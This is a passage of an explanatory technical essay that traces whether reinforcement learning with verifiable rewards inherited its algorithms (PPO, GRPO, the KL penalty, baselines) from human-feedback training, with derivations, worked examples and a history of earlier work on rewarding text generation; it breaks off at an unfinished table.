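# From human-feedback training to reasoning models: how much of the machinery was reused, and whether it was needed

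## Training on human preferences, training on checkable answers, and three tests of dependence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two methods of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. In RLHF, a second neural network, trained on people's judgements of which answers are better, scores the model's answers. In RLVR, a program scores each answer by checking it, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution. RLHF helped to turn language models into usable chatbots in the early 2020s. RLVR is the main method behind the reasoning models that followed from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long stretches of working before they answer. The two methods look much alike, but it is harder to tell whether RLVR needed RLHF or would have appeared in much the same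 form without it.

Both methods start from a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to give each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability. A base model continues text, so it may follow a user's question with an answer or with more questions, because documents contain both. Reinforcement learning treats this network as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, where each action is the next token. One complete answer sampled from the policy during training is a rollout. The training program scores the rollout and adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This requires a way to score answers, but nobody has to write the correct one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or another model write example answers, and the network learns to imitate them token by token.

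### Scoring by human preference

OpenAI gave RLHF its standard three-stage form in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team hired about 40 contractors as labelers. In the first stage, the labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations with SFT.

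The second stage replaced writing with judging. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. Every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36 of them), and on these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For one pair the training loss is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

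Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a labeler would choose $y_w$. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating strength from pairwise contests. It is closely related to the Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs.

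The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Because a reward model therefore has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The labels were noisy. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with about 70% accuracy.

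Reinforcement learning came third, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy began as a copy of the SFT model. It wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, updated the policy. The team subtracted a KL penalty from each score, which was larger the further the policy's probabilities had drifted from those of the SFT model. The penalty guards against over-optimization. A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those in its training data, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will find strange answers that score well but are bad.

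The results made the method famous. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

### Scoring by a check

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*, a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They defined it as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a verification function, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a fixed reward if the answer passes and nothing otherwise. They set the reward at 10 and wrote that they had not tuned it beyond pilot experiments. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test.

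Lambert gives two examples in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. In the first, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model lists the primes, adds them up and puts its final answer, 77, in a box. A few lines of code extract the boxed number and compare it with 77. The model gets a reward of 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

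The second prompt asks for a Python function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number. The check runs the model's code against three unit tests: `fib(0)` must equal 0, `fib(1)` must equal 1 and `fib(10)` must equal 55. If all three pass, the reward is 1, though some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Many different programs would pass, and the tests can confirm a solution that nobody has written down, which is why the team dropped its first choice of name, reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. No short program can decide whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and complete, so developers still use learned preferences for such requests.

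Training then loops over the questions. The policy produces several answers to each one, and the update makes the correct answers more probable. Lambert writes that a run can pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, though well-known runs made far fewer passes. Some of the Tülu 3 experiments made about 13 passes over their data, and the run that produced R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, made 1.6.

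A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by RLVR or by imitation of a model that went through RLVR, to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Asked for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model V3 starts on the poem, while its reasoning model R1 first writes notes about bowls, fins, sunlight and rhythm. On hard problems the notes can run to thousands of tokens. Andrej Karpathy wrote in a year-end review, which Willison (2025) quotes, that models develop such reasoning strategies spontaneously when trained against checkable rewards.

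*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents RLVR as an improvement on RLHF that dispenses with human feedback, which is true of the RLVR reward but not necessarily of the model being trained. Lambert and colleagues, for example, ran RLVR on a model that had already gone through SFT and a round of preference training. A reasoning model's training can also include other rewards that do depend on human feedback. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combines rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic with preference-trained reward models for general requests. In *Lecture 5* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the clean split between the two methods a teaching device that rarely matches practice. Most finished reasoning models have therefore had some RLHF, but this does not establish where their reasoning came from.

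### From 2017 to 2025

The order of events matters for any claim about inheritance. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a large pretrained language model (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*), while another group did similar work on summaries. InstructGPT followed in March 2022.

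OpenAI released o1-preview, the first famous model of this kind, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited o1's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the company's GPT-4o. The name RLVR came later, with Tülu 3 in November 2024. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, with weights that anyone could download. Recipes have continued to change. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a 2026 pattern in which laboratories train many specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merge them into one.

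Human-preference training therefore had a lead of several years, and OpenAI worked on both methods. That makes inheritance plausible. It does not establish it.

### Presence, necessity and timing

Three tests, applied to each part separately, can sort real dependence from resemblance.

1. Presence: do both kinds of training use the part?
2. Necessity: does reasoning training fail without it, and did developers at the time lack a substitute?
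3. Timing: did reasoning models arrive sooner because work on RLHF had already produced it?

A part counts as a technical dependence if RLHF contributed it and it passes the test of necessity or timing. Presence alone shows only shared ancestry. Spanish and French share thousands of words because both descend from Latin, so a list of those words doesn't show that Spanish took them from French.

RLHF and training on checkable answers both build on earlier reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues wrote that once their method had a predicted reward, what remained was a traditional reinforcement learning problem, for which any algorithm suited to the domain could be used. They used two existing algorithms, largely with settings that already worked on ordinary tasks with built-in scores. The optimization half of RLHF therefore came from existing work, and a team with checkable answers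 could have drawn on that work directly. Ziegler and colleagues opened their 2019 paper with a long list of earlier work that applied reinforcement learning to language using scores from a formula, such as a translation's word overlap with a reference version. They turned to human judgement because such formulas were poor measures of what people wanted. Lambert describes updating a model according to whether its answer is correct as almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning.

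A training method can include a component without needing it. InstructGPT and Tülu 3 both used a KL penalty, but Lambert names several later reasoning runs on mathematics that dropped it. Whether a component was necessary also depends on the date, since a substitute that appeared in 2025 could not have helped a team that was stuck in 2023. The component's origin matters too. Reasoning training needs a capable base model, but this doesn't make it dependent on RLHF, because base models did not come from RLHF.

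Timing is the hardest of the three tests to judge, because nobody can rerun the years after 2017 without the human-feedback work. According to Lambert, several sources suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. If base models were the bottleneck, a tool that was ready in 2022 could not be put to this use for another two years, and having it early saved only the time it would have taken to build once the models were good enough.

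Five things could have passed from one kind of training to the other:

- The algorithm, meaning PPO with its KL penalty and later variants such as GRPO, the cheaper relative that DeepSeek used.
- The software that spreads sampling, scoring and updating over many processors. Ziegler and colleagues released code for reward modelling and fine-tuning as early as 2019.
- The reward models themselves. RLVR seems to throw these away by definition, but a trained reward model can still help to start a run, or score the answers that no program can check.
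- Know-how, the small practical choices that keep a run from collapsing. The Tülu 3 team switched off dropout (the random silencing of parts of a network during training), as Ziegler and colleagues had done five years before.
- Money and attention. ChatGPT, whose training included RLHF, may have brought laboratories the funds, the staff and the confidence to try reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

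The tests do not apply equally well to all five. An experimenter can remove the KL penalty from a training run, or swap one algorithm for another, and see what changes. Nobody can test what would have happened without ChatGPT's success, so the argument about money and attention has to rely almost entirely on timing.

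## What the two methods share mathematically

The algorithm is the easiest to trace of the five things that reasoning training could have taken from RLHF, because researchers published it as formulas. The formulas for RLHF and RLVR differ only in the reward, and most of what they share predates both methods.

### One objective with two rewards

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

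$$J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to that whole answer. The symbol $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. The reward model $r_\phi$ has its own parameters $\phi$, which stay fixed at this stage.

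The second term is the KL penalty, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model. The logarithm is zero when both models give the answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy makes the answer more likely than the reference does. Its average over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and the policy makes each of them 5% more probable than the reference does, the logarithm is about 49, and with $\beta$ at 0.05 the answer loses about 2.4 points.

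The RLVR objective is

$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, v(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the result of the verification function. Only $r_\phi$ has changed. With the reward of 10 used in Tülu 3, the drift in the example above would cost a correct answer about a quarter of its reward.

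The settings barely changed either, perhaps no more than they would if a team moved from one reward model to another. Lambert and colleagues ran PPO against a reward model and against their checks, and listed both configurations. The two share the same clipping range, sampling temperature, weight on the critic's loss, and 10-point penalty for unfinished answers. For the checks, they allowed longer answers (2,048 tokens instead of 1,024), used a third as many rollouts, and made four rounds of updates on each batch instead of one.

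Researchers had swapped the reward inside one algorithm long before RLVR had a name. Ziegler and colleagues tested their 2019 method with a classifier that scored text as positive or negative. In some runs, PPO used this score directly as the reward. In others, the team used the score in place of a human labeler to choose between continuations, then trained a reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the learned reward worked nearly as well as the score itself. Like a unit test, the classifier gave PPO a fixed function of the text to optimize, although it measured sentiment rather than correctness.

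### From the objective to an update

To improve the policy, the training program needs the gradient of the objective, meaning the direction in which to nudge the parameters. Write $R(x,y)$ for everything inside the square brackets. For a single prompt the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible answers of just ten tokens. The way out is an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient back into an average over answers that the policy itself produces:

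$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R \,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \sum_y \pi_\theta \, R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

A program can estimate an average from a few samples. $R$ also depends on $\theta$ through the KL penalty, which adds the term $-\beta \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ to the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey that derives both methods in one notation, shows that this term is zero, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to 0.

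The final expression contains no derivative of the reward. The reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient of the policy's log-probability, so it can come from a neural network, a person or a few lines of code that compare two integers. A developer can therefore replace the reward model with a check, such as a unit test, without changing the rest of the update. Unit tests would not work with a method that needed the reward's derivative.

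The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update raises the probability of every token in a high-reward answer and lowers it for every token in a low-reward answer.

In this raw form the estimate is noisy. Reward models' scores have no natural zero, as their training loss showed. If all the scores were near 100, the update would strongly raise the probability of every answer it sampled, and it would take many samples to separate the good answers from the bad. Subtracting a baseline $b$, a guess at the typical reward for the prompt, reduces this noise. It doesn't bias the gradient as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from, because $\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\,]$ is then again a constant times the gradient of 1, which is zero. The difference $R - b$ is called the advantage, and it is positive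 for answers better than expected and negative for worse ones.

This completes the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. PPO and GRPO differ from it mainly in how they choose the baseline and how often they reuse an answer.

### Ratio, clipping and critic in PPO

REINFORCE uses each batch of answers for one update and throws it away. Sampling is expensive, so it would be cheaper to make several updates from the same batch. After the first update, though, the answers come from a policy that no longer exists. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by weighting each action by a probability ratio. For a language model the action is a token, and the ratio is

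$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. PPO then maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and the clip function holds the ratio within a narrow band. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the updates raise the probability until it reaches 0.12, where the clipped term goes flat and the push stops. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. The minimum covers the case where a token has moved the wrong way. Suppose the advantage is positive but updates to other tokens have dragged the probability down to 0.07.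 The unclipped term is then the smaller of the two, so the push upwards stays on.

PPO takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the final reward. Write $V_t$ for its prediction just before token $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward that arrives at that token. The advantage combines the changes in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

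In a simplified answer with two steps, the critic predicts a reward of 0.25 before the key step and 0.70 after it, and the finished answer earns a reward of 1. The two changes are 0.45 and 0.30. With $\lambda = 0$, the key step is credited only with its own change, 0.45, which is precise if the critic is right but misleading if it is wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, it is credited with 0.75, the actual reward minus the first prediction. This estimate is noisier but doesn't rely on the critic's later predictions. Tülu 3 used $\lambda = 0.95$ with both kinds of reward, which would give 0.735 here.

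The critic takes a lot of memory. PPO in RLHF can keep four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference, the critic and the reward model. RLVR removes the reward model, leaving three.

### Baselines from a group of answers

Sampling several answers to the same prompt provides a baseline that takes less compute, since the rewards of the other answers show what a typical answer receives. "Buy 4 REINFORCE samples, get a baseline for free!" (Kool et al., 2019) describes a version of this called the leave-one-out method, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

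Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO on the same principle. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the answer receives this same number. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping and drops the critic, which with a program as the reward leaves two networks in memory. Shao and colleagues gave a second reason besides cost. A reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token before it.

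They also moved the KL penalty. In the usual RLHF version of PPO the penalty is part of the reward, so it passes through the critic and into the advantages. GRPO subtracts it separately, with this estimate for each token:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

This is zero when the two models assign the token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 for a token whose probability has doubled and 0.31 for one whose probability has halved.

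GRPO can be even closer to REINFORCE than it looks from its formula. If the training program makes only one update per batch, as in the DeepSeekMath run, the current and old policies are the same when the program computes the gradient, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. GRPO is then REINFORCE with a group baseline, a rescaling and a KL penalty.

### Four answers to one prompt

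Suppose a policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct. A check returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Software that divides by three gets 1.5 and −0.5.)

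If a reward model scores the same four answers at 2.1, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.8, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.914.

| Answer | Check | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward-model score | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.1 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | −0.4 | −1.20 | −1.47 |
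| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

From here on, the code that updates the policy works with four lists of tokens and four advantages. The calculation is the same whether a program or a network produced the rewards. The two baselines are also nearly the same. Leave-one-out gives each reward's difference from the group mean multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3, while GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation. GRPO's advantages are therefore the same whether a correct answer earns a reward of 1 or 10.

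The same formula can still behave differently on reward-model scores and check results. The reward model scored the fourth answer slightly above average even though it is wrong, so the update makes that answer a little more probable. The check can't cause this unless it is faulty, but it gives a near miss the same score as nonsense. If all four answers fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Reward-model scores almost never tie exactly, but dividing by their standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.70 give advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, so a difference that is probably noise affects the update nearly as strongly as a correct answer does in the table.

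### Where each term came from

Schulman and colleagues developed PPO and first tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39. They then tested PPO on 49 Atari games. The ratio was older, and they credited it to Kakade and Langford's 2002 work. The use of a critic dates back at least to the 1990s. RLHF researchers reused all of this with few changes. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, ran an existing implementation of PPO with default values for most of its settings.

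The KL penalty first appeared with rewards computed by a program, although it is usually justified by a problem in RLHF, where reward models are unreliable far from their training data. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to improve it against rules of music theory, such as staying in key, resolving leaps and not repeating a note too often. They penalized the tuned network for diverging from a frozen copy of the original, so that it would retain what it had learned from real songs. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing.

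In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded a network for writing chemical formulas that a chemistry program judged valid and drug-like. The network could score well by repeating the single letter N or writing long strings of carbon atoms, so the team had to add extra penalties. A computed reward can be as easy to exploit as a learned one when it measures the goal badly. Jaques and colleagues borrowed the idea of penalizing distance from a prior policy from KL control, a branch of control theory, and cited work on it from 2007.

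Ziegler and colleagues, who credited Jaques for the penalty, applied it to a language model with 774 million parameters. They replaced the earlier learning rule, a form of Q-learning, with PPO, and added a controller that raised or lowered $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to keep the drift near a chosen target. These substantial changes produced the version in the objectives above. The PPO paper also tests a KL penalty, but that penalty measures the distance from the policy before the latest update and so limits the size of a single step, whereas the RLHF penalty limits the total distance from a fixed starting point. Wang and colleagues point out that the two penalties also measure the divergence in opposite directions.

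The group baseline reached language models by two routes at almost the same time. One came from RLHF research, where Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO was needlessly complex. They wrote that its machinery exists to limit the unstable updates of a policy that starts from random behavior. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much more stable. In their RLHF runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and the setting of $\lambda$ that relied least on the critic's later estimates gave the highest reward. They returned to REINFORCE and to Kool's leave-one-out baseline. With four answers per prompt, the leave-one-out method produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 68% for PPO.

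The gap was far wider on a dialogue task with a Llama model, 64% against 32%. The PPO model's answers on that task averaged only 16 tokens, compared with about 60 for the leave-one-out model, so some of the gap may reflect a PPO run that went badly. All the models had about 7 billion parameters and wrote short answers. These results are good evidence that preference training can work without a critic, but weaker evidence about long chains of thought.

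*DeepSeekMath* appeared in the same month, February 2024, and arrived at a nearly identical baseline through work on mathematics. It too came partly from RLHF practice. Shao and colleagues started from PPO as InstructGPT had used it, including the KL penalty, and noted that comparing answers within a group suits reward models because those models learn from comparisons. GRPO, which later became the best-known algorithm for training reasoning models, was thus first presented with a learned reward in mind.

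| Term | Earliest source named here | Part played by RLHF research |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a baseline | Williams, 1992 | passed on |
| Critic | 1990s | passed on |
| Probability ratio | Kakade and Langford, 2002 | passed on |
| Clipping | Schulman and colleagues, 2017 | passed on |
| KL penalty to a frozen pretrained model | Jaques and colleagues, 2016 | adapted to large language models |
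| Leave-one-out baseline | Kool and colleagues, 2019 | adapted to large language models |
| Group mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | Shao and colleagues, 2024 | supplied the version of PPO that GRPO simplified |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | Christiano and colleagues, 2017, for deep networks | invented in this form |

The last row contains the only term that originated in RLHF research, though it built on earlier attempts to learn rewards from people and on a formula from 1952. It is also the only term that RLVR removes.

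### The same algorithms and new intuitions

Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, tells his students that RLHF and RLVR use the same algorithms but that the intuitions for building models have changed. The worked example shows how the same algorithm can call for different intuitions. When rewards are 1 or 0, the policy learns from a problem only if some of its answers pass and others fail. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 96% of groups of four contain no correct answer. At a success rate of 50%, seven groups in eight are mixed. Developers of reasoning models therefore measure how often the model already solves each problem and, in several recipes that Lambert lists, keep those with a success rate of roughly 20% to 80%. Under GRPO, a correct answer also gets a larger advantage when it is rarer, with 3.87 for one among sixteen and 1.73 for one among four.

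RLHF did little to prepare teams to choose problems by their success rate. A request for a poem has no success rate, and a reward model gives usable differences between responses on almost every prompt. A team with years of experience in preference training would have had the update rule ready but would still have had to learn which problems to train on. If Lambert is right about the intuitions, the matching formulas make it look as though reasoning training reused more of RLHF than it did.

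### What matching equations leave open

Identical equations show that both methods contain the same machinery, but not that one depended on the other. A shared ancestor would be just as likely to produce them, since there are only so many ways to make well-rewarded answers more probable. Wang and colleagues write even supervised fine-tuning in this form, as a policy gradient in which every token of every example gets a weight of 1. A form broad enough to include plain imitation cannot show which method borrowed from which.

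By the end of 2017, Williams, Schulman and Jaques had published every part of the RLVR objective and a way to optimize it, and none of those parts required human feedback. This suggests that RLVR did not need to inherit its algorithm from RLHF. RLHF may still have affected when RLVR was developed, because Ziegler and colleagues were the first to combine the parts on a large language model, and DeepSeek's researchers started from the RLHF version.

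The formulas are also the same whether $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a raw base model or one that has already gone through preference training, and whether the critic starts as a copy of the policy or of a reward model. In Tülu 3, the critic started as a reward model.

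## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers before o1

Several teams made the published formulas work on text, using small models and narrow tasks, and some did so before RLHF existed. One of the earliest papers appeared in November 2015, nineteen months before Christiano and colleagues published their work on human preferences.

### Training on translation and caption scores

In the mid-2010s, translation models learned by predicting each word of a human translation from the correct words before it. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two problems with this in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. When translating, the model has to continue from its own words, so an early mistake can throw off the rest of the sentence. Researchers also judged translations by a different standard, usually BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation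 shares with a human version. BLEU has no usable derivative, so the team used REINFORCE, which does not need one.

Plain REINFORCE still failed. A randomly initialized network choosing among some 10,000 words at every position almost never writes a sentence that earns a reward, and the team could not get such runs to converge in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, started from a network already trained to imitate human text, which in effect chooses among about 50 words at each step. MIXER then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. On German-to-English translation of TED talk subtitles, BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7.

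The same paper has an early example of a model improving on its reward while getting worse on a related measure. For headline writing, Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE, another word-overlap score, as the reward. ROUGE rose from 13.0 to 16.2, but BLEU fell from 8.2 to 5.8.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) simplified the method. Its reward was CIDEr, which compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same image. Its baseline was the score of the caption the model produces when it always picks the most probable word, so it needed no critic. Training made sampled captions more probable if they beat the baseline and the others less probable. The method raised the best CIDEr score on a public leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7.

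This soon became an established line of research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (January 2017), a general survey, already had a section on text generation. Luo's *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) called the self-critical method a popular way to train sequence generators. It replaced the method's baseline with one from 2016, the average score of the other captions sampled for the same image. Ahmadian and colleagues brought this leave-one-out baseline into RLHF four years later. People had written the reference translations and captions used in all this work, but nobody rated or compared the models' outputs.

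### Training on whether a query returns the right answer

*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) came much closer to RLVR than work that used BLEU or CIDEr as the reward, because it rewarded correctness rather than resemblance to a human text. Given a question such as which college the television presenter Jeff Corwin went to, its network wrote a short program to look up the answer in Freebase, a large database of facts. An interpreter ran the program, and the reward was F1, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the returned list matched the correct one. The dataset's 3,098 training questions came with answers, but the team used no example programs, so the network had to learn how to reach each answer by itself, as in RLVR on mathematics.

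The baseline was also close to that of GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced more than seven years later. For each question, it was the average reward of the five most probable programs, weighted by probability. Training made programs that beat this average more likely.

Plain REINFORCE got stuck here too, at an F1 of 47.8 on held-out questions, because correct programs were too rare at the start. The team therefore searched widely for the best program for each question, trained the network to imitate the results, and repeated the process with the improved network. This form of expert iteration reached 60.1. Feeding the best programs back into REINFORCE raised the score to 67.2. On the test set the system scored 69.0, compared with 66.8 for the best earlier system trained on answers alone. Liang and colleagues also described a weakness that RLVR shares. A program that looks up where someone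 was born, when the question asks where they died, earns full reward if the places are the same.

In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to translate questions into SQL, the standard database query language. They ran each query the network produced and gave a reward of −2 if it was invalid, −1 if it ran but returned the wrong result, and +1 if the result was right. They used REINFORCE only for the query's conditions, because these can come in any order and imitation would wrongly penalize a correct query that listed them differently from the example.

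The paper's abstract reports that the share of queries with the right result rose from 35.9% to 59.4%. Most of that gain came from a better network design, which reached 57.1% without reinforcement learning. Adding the reward raised the result by another 2.3 points. According to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021), later researchers also found that reinforcement learning helped only a little on this task.

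### Unit tests and worked solutions

By 2022, researchers could start from language models already trained on billions of words or lines of code. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained such a model on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with unit tests. The reward was −1 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test, and +1 for one that passed every test. The algorithm was REINFORCE with the self-critical baseline, and the paper credits both MIXER and the captioning work. A second network learned to predict the test result, and its predictions weighted the individual tokens. Unlike a reward model in RLHF, this network learned from test results rather than human judgements.

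The best version solved 2.69% of the test problems at the first attempt, a record for a model fine-tuned on APPS. As with Seq2SQL, the reward itself contributed little to the result. In a controlled comparison, the starting model solved 2.00%, training with the reward and further imitation raised this to 2.20%, and training with the reward alone lowered it to 1.64%. Le and colleagues took nothing from InstructGPT, though their discussion of limitations mentions it as an example of how reinforcement learning might also align a code model with people's preferences.

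In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning. They showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and asked it to solve thousands of problems step by step. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to generate the next round of solutions. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for a solution that led to it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned to give the answer directly.

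Zelikman and colleagues derive STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Discarding the wrong solutions has the same effect as multiplying their gradients by zero. The training still looks like supervised learning, and it ran on GPT-J's ordinary fine-tuning script.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) derived a similar method from statistics. The method, TRICE, treats the reasoning as an unobserved variable and tries to make the correct answer likely when averaged over all possible lines of reasoning. It keeps one solution per problem in memory and replaces it whenever the model writes a new correct one. If the model is currently right 80% of the time, a new correct solution gets a weight of 0.2 and a new wrong one gets −0.8, the same advantages that REINFORCE would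 assign with a baseline of 0.8. After a wrong attempt, the update also makes the correct solution in memory more likely.

Starting from Google's PaLM 2-M, TRICE solved 74.7% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 53.5% for STaR on the same model. A simpler method, which sampled four solutions per problem and learned from the correct ones, solved 77.9%, although TRICE beat it on a set of 27 other tasks.

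| System | Starting model | Measure | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
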